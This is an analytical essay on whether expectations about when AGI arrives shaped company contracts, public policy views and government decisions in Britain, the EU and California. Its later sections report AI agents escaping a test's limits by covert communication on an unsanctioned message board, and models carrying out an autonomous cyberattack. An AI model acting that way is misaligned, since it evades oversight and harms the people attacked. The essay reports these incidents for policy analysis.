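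Meta is still the firm whose spending was most likely affected by timeline beliefs. In October 2025 it did not yet sell computing power to outsiders, so it had no cloud orders to justify its plans, and its chief executive named the dates that worried him. Microsoft and Amazon had customers waiting for capacity, so expecting AGI later would probably have changed their budgets less.

Executives also sometimes announce large figures that don't reflect a considered plan. Zuckerberg told President Trump at a White House dinner that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States by 2028. Smith reports that a live microphone then caught Zuckerberg apologising and saying he had not been sure which number Trump wanted. Li later explained that the figure covered all of Meta's American investment plans, including business operations.

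### Contracts that mention AGI

Contracts are in some ways better evidence of what firms expect than speeches, because the parties are bound by the terms. For years, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money.

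If a clause ends a company's payments when AGI arrives, the contract is worth less the sooner AGI is expected. Suppose the company receives $1 billion a year until then, and investors discount future payments at 10% a year. If the chance of AGI is 5% a year, the payments are worth about $1 billion / (0.10 + 0.05), or $6.7 billion. If the chance is 20% a year, they are worth about $3.3 billion. Two parties who disagreed about timelines would therefore value the same contract differently, and the terms they agreed on could be evidence of their beliefs.

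However, the contract defined AGI more by profit than by ability. According to documents that The Information described in 2024 and Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system that matched people at every task would not have met that test if it earned little. A price based on this clause would therefore mostly reflect expectations of commercial success.

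The companies rewrote the terms in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The main provisions treated AGI differently:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
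- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI.

Microsoft thus gained protection against losing the models if AGI came early. In 2019, when most forecasters thought AGI was decades away, it could have given up its rights to the models after AGI at little expected cost. The new terms may mean that Microsoft had come to think AGI more likely by 2032. But its expected loss was the chance of AGI multiplied by the value of the licence, and the licence had become far more valuable as OpenAI's sales grew, so Microsoft would have wanted the protection even if its timelines had not changed.

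In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their revenue terms. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in the words of Microsoft's announcement. Willison and The Verge concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. OpenAI (2026) said the amendment would bring greater predictability.

Replacing an uncertain end date with a fixed one doesn't show how soon OpenAI and Microsoft expected AGI, because the same amendment also capped OpenAI's total payments, ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI, made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to sell through other clouds. There is no way to tell how much of the bargain was about AGI. The companies renegotiated the clause twice, so an undefined or disputed AGI date was evidently at least a commercial nuisance.

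Amazon's investment in OpenAI is even less informative. In February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* passed on a report by The Information about terms still under negotiation. Amazon would pay $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or went public. GeekWire found that the milestone is blacked out in Amazon's filing, so the link to AGI remains speculation. Boardroom Alpha's copy of the filing shows that Amazon's obligation ends if it has not invested the money by 31 December 2028.

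Even if the hidden milestone were AGI, Amazon could have signed the contract while thinking AGI by 2028 was almost impossible. It would owe nothing under that condition if AGI did not arrive, and if AGI did arrive, it would buy shares at a price agreed in early 2026.

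## Does telling people that AI will arrive sooner change the policies they support?

In company budgets and contracts, the influence of beliefs about AGI is hard to separate from that of orders, rivalry and finance. A survey experiment can change when people are told AI will arrive while holding those other factors constant. The Sentience Institute, which surveys Americans about AI, proposed the hypothesis to test. In *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, it wrote that if people expect AGI or human-level AI within five years, policymakers should expect more public support for AI legislation in the near future.

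### One forecast with three different dates

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a version of this question on 2,440 American adults. Menon's university, UC Merced, describes the procedure in *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In March 2024, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in a wide range of jobs, including software engineering and nursing. The text dated this "transformative AI" to 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group saw no timeline.

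Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including job retraining, a universal basic income, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

Shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of retraining, basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three vignette groups and compared them with the control group, they found more concern about technological unemployment but no change in policy preferences.

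Menon and Zhang assigned people to groups at random, so their experiment is better evidence about the effect of dates than any comparison of people who already disagree about them. All the groups had access to the same AI products and the same news that month. The vignettes also described the same threat to the same kinds of job, so a difference between the 2026 and 2060 groups would come from the date or from something people inferred from it, such as how good today's AI must be.

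The pooled comparison is less useful because the control group did not read that experts expected AI to replace nurses and programmers. The extra concern among those who did could come from the prediction itself rather than its date.

Accounts of the results differ on how the forecasts affected worry about jobs. UC Merced reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but also that only the 2060 vignette raised worry significantly. The second statement better fits the article's abstract. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one about losing a job within the next decade. That is odd if readers took the date literally, since a threat due in 36 years is no reason to fear the next ten.

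Menon and Zhang suspect that people found 2060 more believable, but the result could also be due to chance. Three vignettes and at least eight outcomes make at least 24 comparisons with the control group. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in every 24 would look significant even if the vignettes had no effect.

### Why a forecast might have no visible effect

People may not have believed the forecast. They may have believed it but already expected something similar. Their expectations may have changed without affecting their views on policy. Or the vignettes may have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

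The sample size gives a rough idea of how large an effect the experiment could have missed. Four equal groups would have 610 people each. For a yes/no question that divides opinion evenly, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

√(0.25/610 + 0.25/610) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval would then extend 5.6 points either side of the estimate, and the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about eight points. Comparing all 1,830 readers with the control group narrows the interval to 4.6 points either side. Questions with more than two possible answers would give somewhat more precision. The null result is therefore good evidence against a large increase in support for these policies, but the experiment could easily have missed a shift of three or four points.

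Menon and Zhang asked participants when jobs would be automated, so they could check whether the vignettes changed expectations. UC Merced reports that participants predicted automation "somewhat sooner" after reading about rapid AI development, but their views on when job losses would occur did not change meaningfully. The vignettes therefore seem to have changed expected dates only a little.

That greatly limits what the experiment can show about how timeline beliefs affect support for policies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 2026 vignette moved the average expected date two years earlier than the 2060 vignette did, and that expecting automation ten years earlier would raise support for basic income by ten points. The groups would then differ by only two points, and researchers would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Similarly,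 if the estimated effect of a two-year shift is zero with a margin of error of 5.6 points, the estimate for a ten-year shift is zero with a margin of 28 points. People whose expected date moved by ten years might therefore change their policy views a great deal, and this experiment would not have detected it.

Disbelief could plausibly explain why expectations barely moved, but Menon and Zhang's data cannot confirm this because they did not test whether the forecasters' credibility mattered. They also questioned people only once, so they could not measure how much any individual's expectations changed. The average could hide changes in opposite directions. For example, a 2030 vignette might bring the date forward for someone who expected 2050 and push it back for someone who expected 2027. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, found that people's responses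 to scientific information about automation depended on their prior beliefs. On average, the information made their German and American respondents less concerned about the labour market.

Earlier experiments support the explanation that people can change their expectations without changing their policy views. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019) summarises three experiments by Zhang in which raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. According to a later review, the information did change people's factual beliefs about the risk. However, the experiments concerned the risk of automation in general and did not compare different dates for AGI.

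### Did many people already expect AI soon?

Some survey results suggest that most Americans already thought AGI was about two years away, in which case a vignette that said 2026 would have given them no new information. In 2023, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) asked American adults how many years remained until several milestones. The median answer was two years for the first AGI, and five years for both the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence.

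Those answers are hard to take at face value. Specialists use AGI and human-level AI to mean much the same thing, yet respondents put them three years apart. They also expected superintelligence no later than human-level AI. Many were probably guessing what unfamiliar terms meant. Respondents could also answer that a milestone had already been reached or never would be, so the medians probably describe only those who gave a number of years.

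*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey, found very different results. It reports answers from 1,026 adults, out of a random sample of 4,046, collected between June and October 2024. The survey asked first whether each development would ever happen, and then when. Only 28.4% expected AGI, mostly more than 20 years away, while 40.9% expected AI to cause mass unemployment. Differences in the questions may explain more of the gap between the two countries' results than differences between the countries themselves.

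People also have room to revise their dates when the question is more specific. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

Short timelines among the public could therefore explain why the 2026 vignette had little effect compared with no vignette, but not why the 2026 and 2060 groups gave such similar answers. People who already expected AGI by 2026 could have pushed their estimate back 34 years after reading the 2060 forecast, and if dates mattered to them, they should have become less worried and less supportive of new policies.

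Support for slowing AI was already considerable but had room to rise. In 2023, 49% of respondents in the Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* said AI development was too fast, 30% said its pace was fine and 2.5% said it was too slow.

Another possibility is that policy views depend less on when advanced AI arrives than on what people think it will do. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' disagreements about the economy came mainly from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less from different beliefs about the pace of progress. The public and economists gave similar chances of moderate or rapid progress (59% and 61%, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, 2026), but they wanted different policies. Experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also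 supported a job guarantee and universal basic income. Beliefs about pace can't explain much of that difference, since they were nearly the same.

### Stories about AI, and first-hand use of ChatGPT

Other researchers have changed people's policy views in experiments that didn't mention when advanced AI might arrive, which suggests that a short survey can shift such views.

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a made-up politician's statement that automation and AI would lead to a better future, a worse one or an uncertain one. Others read no statement. None of the statements mentioned a year.

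Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, varied people's direct experience of AI. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts three tasks: improve a harsh email about a workplace dispute, judge two opposing texts on universal basic income, and answer questions about a difficult passage. They told about half to use ChatGPT and the rest to work without it. The median participant took 28 minutes to complete the whole survey.

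| Study | What differed between groups | Effect on policy views |
|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | The year in a forecast of job-threatening AI | No general increase in support with earlier dates |
| Battiston and colleagues | A politician's account of AI's effects and promise of action | Share wanting politicians to intervene: up 6.7 points (pessimistic), up 4.0 (balanced), down 2.6 (optimistic) |
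| Haslberger and colleagues | Whether people used ChatGPT for the tasks | Share wanting government to limit some AI: down 8.3 points; support for state-provided training: up 0.21 on a five-point scale |

The effect sizes are not directly comparable because the treatments differed in content as well as strength. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and lower wages and promised to protect workers, so readers may have adopted the politician's proposal without changing their view of AI. Menon and Zhang's vignettes gave only a forecast and left readers to decide what the government should do.

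The studies also measured different outcomes. Battiston and colleagues' clearest result came from a broad question about whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Their results for particular policies were much less consistent. Even the optimistic statement slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by about as much as the pessimistic one. Menon and Zhang asked about particular policies, where Battiston and colleagues' results would also lead us to expect small effects.

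Sample size may explain some of the contrast. Among Americans alone, Battiston and colleagues found that the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.3 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 10. An experiment with groups of 610 would miss a true effect of that size about four times in ten. Battiston and colleagues' weaker results are less certain than they appear in the table. The 2.6-point fall after the optimistic statement has a p-value of 0.033 with statistical controls but 0.095 in a simpler test without them.

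Battiston and colleagues required participants to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. The effects were roughly twice as large among the 8,846 people who made few mistakes. Those people may differ from the rest in other ways, but the result suggests that careless reading can hide much of a text's influence.

In Haslberger and colleagues' study, using ChatGPT reduced support for limits on AI without making people more afraid for their own jobs. The 95% interval for the fall in support runs from about 2 to 14 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The share who thought AI would replace them within five years was 2.7 points lower among ChatGPT users, a difference well within the margin of error. Users were also 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity.

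Haslberger and colleagues think people who used ChatGPT expected to benefit personally but worried about others, and therefore wanted the state to help. Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT nudged them towards social spending during the task about basic income. Both groups read the same two texts, but the ChatGPT group also saw its assessment of the arguments. This would not so easily explain why that group became less keen to limit AI.

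Of the three experiments, this one most closely resembles a capability gain. Participants learned what an existing product could do, and on average they wanted fewer restrictions on AI and more training for workers. If ordinary use has the same effect, better products could reduce public support for AI regulation even as forecasts that AGI will arrive sooner give people a reason to want more regulation. But the participants were early users in 2023, and the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* warns that perceived job risk may rise as companies use more powerful AI.

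### Citizens, officials and investors

A single vignette is also a weak substitute for years of news. Three years of reading about new models, listening to executives and watching colleagues use AI may have changed someone's expected date far more than any survey text could. A text's effect may also not last. Two months after their main survey, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no differences in policy views between the groups. A follow-up of that size could miss a lasting effect of two or three points, but the effect of the pessimistic statement had probably not lasted at full strength.

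Stating support also takes less effort than acting on it. Almost 43% of Battiston and colleagues' participants said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% signed one on the petition website. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about three percentage points. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention but had no clear effect on willingness to sign.

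Menon and Zhang asked mostly about policies concerning unemployment. They did not ask about safety tests for advanced models, limits on computing power or a pause in development, which people worried about early AGI most often propose. An American who doubts a basic income is the answer to AI in 2026 might still want the government to inspect the models.

Public opinion may influence legislators, but ministers, investors and donors also act on their own beliefs, and they have more time and reason to think about dates than someone filling in a survey. Existing experiments on such people varied things other than timelines. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, found that stories about AI's social, ethical and economic effects persuaded US state legislators as much as expert information did. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025),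 in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's launch. Any change in their views could come from the product, the publicity or a revised belief about when AI will arrive.

The best evidence that decision-makers act on new beliefs about AI comes from companies. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff gave randomly chosen German firms information about AI's documented productivity gains or its adoption in their industry. Respondents came to think AI had more potential, and a year later their firms were more likely to have adopted it if the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. A survey of people without that authority could have found the same change in belief but no change in behaviour. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) ran a similar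 experiment with 2,000 American and British managers, using information about productivity gains and the replacement of workers. Both studies concern what AI can do for a business, and neither tested the effect of information about when AGI would arrive.

More experiments are under way. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered in June 2026, shows participants different videos and different information about capital, and measures support for AI regulation among other outcomes. *Anticipating AI* studies how beliefs about technological progress affect decisions about learning, but its researchers are keeping the design secret so participants do not find out what it tests. Neither appears to be aimed at officials or investors.

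A study that filled the gap would recruit people who control money or draft laws, such as legislative staff, fund managers and foundation officers, and first ask each of them about their AI timeline. Everyone would then see the same benchmark scores and AI revenue figures. Researchers could also show half the sample a forecast of 17 years to high-level machine intelligence and the other half a forecast of 34 years, which are the results Grace and colleagues got from two question formats. Each forecast would appear with the question that produced it, and researchers would explain the difference afterwards. Because both forecasts are real survey results about the same milestone, participants would have less reason to infer that one group of experts knew something the other did not.

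The researchers would then ask participants for their dates again, along with their views of current AI and its profits, to check that the treatment had changed only the dates. The outcome should be a real decision. Fund managers could divide real money between investments, foundation officers could rank live grant applications, and legislative staff could choose which briefings to request for their members. Repeating the questions several months later would show whether the new belief had lasted.

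The main obstacle would be finding enough participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in a yes/no decision, researchers would need about 780 people, more than the number of members in the US Congress. They could use fewer if they also recorded a comparable decision before the treatment. If the two decisions had a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier one would remove 64% of the variance and reduce the number needed to about 280. But people who have just recorded a decision may stick to it to be consistent, which would make a real effect of the date harder to detect.

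## Did governments act on forecasts, on products in use or on incidents?

No experiment has randomly assigned ministers different AGI forecasts and tracked their votes, but governments leave a large written record, and the easiest way to use it is to count mentions of AI. The 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index found 1,247 mentions in national legislative proceedings in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, a rise of 74%. The 2025 edition counted 1,557 for 2023 and 1,889 for 2024, a rise of 21%. The two editions' counts for 2023 differ by more than 600, so it is safer to compare years within one edition. Both show legislators paying more attention to AI after ChatGPT's launch.

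Counts of AI mentions cannot show why legislators were paying attention. A mention could come from a member who fears AGI by 2030, one whose constituents have lost work to a chatbot, or one who wants a data centre in the district. One speaker can also have several reasons. In one answer in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, discussed AI that builds its own successors, cyberattacks on public bodies and AI's benefits for health research.

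### What each cause should leave in the record

Process tracing, which reconstructs a decision from its documents, works best if the researcher decides what each explanation predicts before reading them.

| Possible cause | What the record should contain | What would be surprising if this cause had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline beliefs | References to systems that do not exist yet but may arrive soon | A deadline based on a forecast, or an official's note that the decision could wait if AGI were further off |
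| Products in use | References to current systems, their users and their everyday harms | A draft reopened soon after a launch, with new duties that fit the product |
| Incidents | References to a particular event | A measure that nobody had planned before the event and that addresses what went wrong |

The middle column lists what *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014) calls hoop tests. Failing one casts serious doubt on an explanation, but passing one does little to confirm it. The last column lists smoking-gun tests. BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, explains that passing one strongly supports an explanation, while failing one only weakens it. Weaker evidence of either kind is called a straw in the wind.

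The difference depends on how likely the evidence is if dates influenced the decision and how likely it is if they did not. The figures below are invented and assume a researcher who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that dates influenced the decision.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if dates mattered | Chance if they did not | Belief that dates mattered, if found | Belief, if not found |
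|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |

A minister who was worried about AI timelines would almost certainly mention future AI in a speech, but so would many ministers who were not. Looking for such mentions is therefore a hoop test, meaning that finding none is strong evidence against the worry, while finding one is only weak evidence for it.

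Laws about future abilities are easy to misread as evidence of short timelines. A parliament can ban human cloning decades before anyone can clone a human, because legislators need only think it possible. Showing that the expected date mattered requires some sign in the record that officials thought the technology was near and would otherwise have waited. The causes in the table can also work together, so strong evidence for one is not evidence against the others.

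### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) treats it as a record of how the Commission saw AI's risks before ChatGPT brought the technology to the public. The proposal regulated AI by use, so software that screened job applicants would have faced stricter rules than a spam filter. A model that could do both did not fit this scheme well.

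Member states had noticed this problem before ChatGPT was released. On 18 November 2022, 12 days before the release, their ambassadors agreed on a text with a separate section on general-purpose AI, and ministers adopted the text in December. The section left most details for the Commission to settle later.

The European Parliament was still working on its own version of the AI Act. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* reports that these systems led members to reconsider their plans and postpone a committee vote scheduled for 26 April 2023. On 11 May the committees agreed on a text with new duties for developers of foundation models, which other companies can adapt to many tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) calls these duties perhaps the most significant change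 from the earlier drafts.

Linklaters' *EU's AI Act moves to the final stage of adoption* reports that developers would have to assess and reduce risks and register their models before release. Companies offering systems like ChatGPT would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated.

This is nearly conclusive evidence that lawmakers acted on a product in use. Within five months of ChatGPT's launch, Members of Parliament delayed a draft that was nearly ready, a news agency reported the reason at the time, and one of the new duties fits what ChatGPT does. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) goes further, arguing that ChatGPT's rapid adoption surprised European policymakers and led to the Act's parallel set of rules for general-purpose AI. The ambassadors' text suggests a smaller effect, because officials already planned such rules. ChatGPT probably made the rules stricter and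 more detailed.

Beliefs about the near future may explain some of what legislators added later. In April 2023 the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, joined colleagues in signing an open letter arguing that AI was progressing faster and less predictably than policymakers had expected. In the final negotiations that autumn, governments and Parliament agreed on extra duties for the most powerful models. The Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) list some risks that few ChatGPT users had encountered in 2023, including models that copy themselves or train other models, and problems in keeping models aligned with human intentions.

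Still, the extra duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and outside estimates put GPT-4 above that level. Legislators were therefore regulating a model already on sale, along with its successors. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before most of the Act was originally due to apply. That suggests urgency, but legislators alarmed by ChatGPT itself would have hurried too.

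If the negotiators had expected AGI in 2060, the rules on disclosure and documentation would probably look much the same, but the extra duties for powerful models might have been weaker.

### Britain's 2023 summit and safety institute

Britain's policy changed direction in about ten weeks. On 29 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4's release, the government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. On 24 April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. A month later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In October, a few days before the summit, he said the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute.

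The summit's agenda is the best evidence that beliefs about future AI mattered. Officials concentrated on the most advanced models and on dangers such as loss of control, and campaigners complained that this focus neglected harms AI was already causing. The Government Office for Science also prepared scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030. A government responding only to ChatGPT's effects on schools or newspapers would have had little use for that agenda or those scenarios.

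The order of events weakens the case. The taskforce had its funding a month before Sunak met the company heads and six weeks before he announced the summit. Its original purpose included building Britain's own AI industry and using the technology in public services. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in AI after leaving the EU, which was a reason to host a summit whatever anyone believed about AGI.

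Sunak also did not act as if he expected dangerous AI soon. In the October speech, he quoted the experts' statement that AI might cause human extinction, but told the public not to lose sleep over it and argued against rushing to regulate. A summit and a research institute cost little compared with the harm under discussion, so they would make sense even for a small chance of dangerous AI at some unknown date. The record shows that ministers took extreme future risks seriously, but it contains much less evidence that they had come to expect them soon.

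### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incidents covered include a model helping someone make a biological weapon and a model evading its developer's control.

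No AI system had caused harm on that scale, so products and past incidents alone cannot explain the law's scope. In June 2025, an expert panel appointed by Newsom argued that governments need not wait for a disaster before preparing for it. The panel also wrote that evidence of risks from biological weapons and loss of control had grown within a few months. Under the law, a state department must review the law's main definitions every year as the technology develops, which makes sense if legislators expected AI to change quickly.

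The strongest evidence against timeline beliefs as the cause is Newsom's earlier veto. In September 2024 he rejected SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. If he had become more willing to regulate because AGI seemed closer, he should have signed a bill at least as strict a year later. Instead he signed a milder one, after several well-known forecasters had moved their AGI dates later. The difference between the two bills explains his change of mind better than a new forecast does.

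Several companies were already publishing the kind of safety plans that SB 53 requires, so the law was also less of a burden for them than SB 1047 would have been. The legislators who wrote both bills, however, may have held short timelines throughout. If so, that belief would help explain why California had a bill to sign, but not why Newsom signed SB 53.

### Burnham's call for human control

Burnham's statement of 30 November 2026 is the most promising case for an effect of timeline beliefs, partly because AI had seemed so unimportant to him a few months before. In June, his predecessor, Keir Starmer, had spoken about the temptation to jump to the future, but started with "what we do know" (Starmer, *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, 2026). As Burnham prepared to take over, Manthorpe reported that the incoming team did not see AI as a priority in itself (*Andy Burnham's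 AI Question*). Chatham House thought Burnham might be less vocal about technology than Starmer (*What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy*, 2026).

Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). In September Burnham said AI would top the agenda when Britain took over the G20 presidency.

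The final steps took four days. On Friday 27 November, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits. Burnham called Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis on Saturday, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The government's AI Security Institute (2026), formerly Sunak's safety institute, dated its letter to Burnham on Sunday. On Monday, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that humans must remain in control of AI, and proposed an international agreement.

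The institute wrote that it was highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. AI cannot yet do this, but Burnham then told the committee that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes those words to the institute's letter. In the official transcript they come after the quotation from the letter, so they appear to be Burnham's own. They are the most direct statement in any of the four cases that a decision-maker had come to expect a future ability sooner. Burnham also said that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, which is the kind of urgency that expecting the ability sooner should produce.

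A sceptic could point to the attack on the DWP three days earlier. Burnham told the committee that attackers had used AI tools, and that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham gave this figure in the middle of the remarks about self-improving AI, with the comment "So something is changing". Neither Burnham nor the passages quoted from the letter gave a year for self-improvement.

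The attack cannot explain everything Burnham announced, because the measures differ and some came first.

| Measure | Closest explanation in the record |
|---|---|
| Investigation of the DWP attack and a review of all departments' cyber defences | The attack |
| Amendment to a cyber security bill, promising a review of whether its rules should cover government services | Probably the attack |
| AI at the top of the G20 agenda | Burnham announced this in September, before the attack or the letter |
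| Call for an international agreement on human control of AI | The letter, and talks with AI companies about self-improvement |
| £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils | Present attacks and future models, in unknown proportions |

A stolen password or an unpatched server would have justified the measures in the first two rows, even if AI never improved again. A principle that people must control AI systems that build other AI systems needs a different explanation. Burnham gave one when the MP Liam Byrne questioned him. According to Byrne's account, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham said the intervention had come from conversations with AI companies, the institute and other leaders, and that even some people in the companies were worried about how fast things were accelerating.

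Burnham made these remarks in public after the decision, so they may leave out political motives. The attack had also given the government a reason to look active on AI. But Burnham could have limited the response to cyber security, and it would be rather surprising to bring up self-improvement if its apparent nearness had made no difference. The evidence that timeline beliefs influenced the decision is therefore stronger here than in the other three cases. The decision was also the least binding of the four. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and proposed principles for other countries to discuss.

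### Warnings that combine a date with a demonstration

Expert warnings preceded both British decisions. Their effect can't be attributed solely to forecasts or to existing products, because experts usually describe what current models can do and predict what later ones will do in the same statement. The open letter of March 2023 asked developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories made the next product seem close by pointing to one that people could already try.

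The Security Institute's letter to Burnham combined the two even more closely. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in less than five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

Anyone can use these measurements of existing models to predict when models will reach a given task length. For task length to grow 100-fold, it has to double about 6.6 times, which takes 53 months at the old rate and at most 33 months at the new one. A minister who accepts that the new trend will continue would therefore expect that date at least 20 months sooner, without consulting a forecaster. In this case the capability gain is the original cause and acts through the timeline belief, so there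 may be no clear answer to which of them persuaded Burnham.

According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the letter also cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth roughly twice what the company paid its researchers, excluding shares. This again describes the present, but it matters to the prime minister because of what it suggests about the next few years.

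A warning from someone who isn't presenting a new model would separate the two better. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 9 September 2026, over the danger of human extinction, is close to such a case. The same day, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in Parliament that day. Prime Minister Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and pointed to the promotion of the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who now had a seat at the Cabinet table.

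That promotion came too early for the resignation to have caused it. The chair of a House of Commons committee had already congratulated Narayan on the new role in a letter dated 4 September. Without that date, the promotion would look like a response to the warning.

Even this episode does not isolate the effect of a warning. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe how the heads of AI companies added to the surge in attention by calling for a slowdown, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at around the same time. Hubinger's statement also included both a probability and a period, and someone could find a 10% chance of extinction alarming whether it applied to the next ten years or the next fifty.

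### Did the 2026 intrusions change policy by themselves?

The attack on Hugging Face did prompt parliamentary scrutiny. In a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee chair, Chi Onwurah, described how OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. She asked Narayan what the incident meant for Britain's safety framework, whether companies had to report such events, how developers would prevent models from bypassing their controls, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. None of these questions depends on when AGI will arrive, and the letter names the event that prompted them. This is good evidence that an incident influenced what Parliament asked of the government.

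*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of the US Congress also demanded urgent action to understand the attack and prevent others. The White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models at about the same time but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether it responds to the attack.

So far, the intrusions seem to have changed the questions legislators ask more than they have changed binding rules. Almost three months after Onwurah asked about voluntary commitments, Burnham was still asking companies to cooperate. The cyber security bill sets duties for essential services and data centres, and it covers attacks of every kind.

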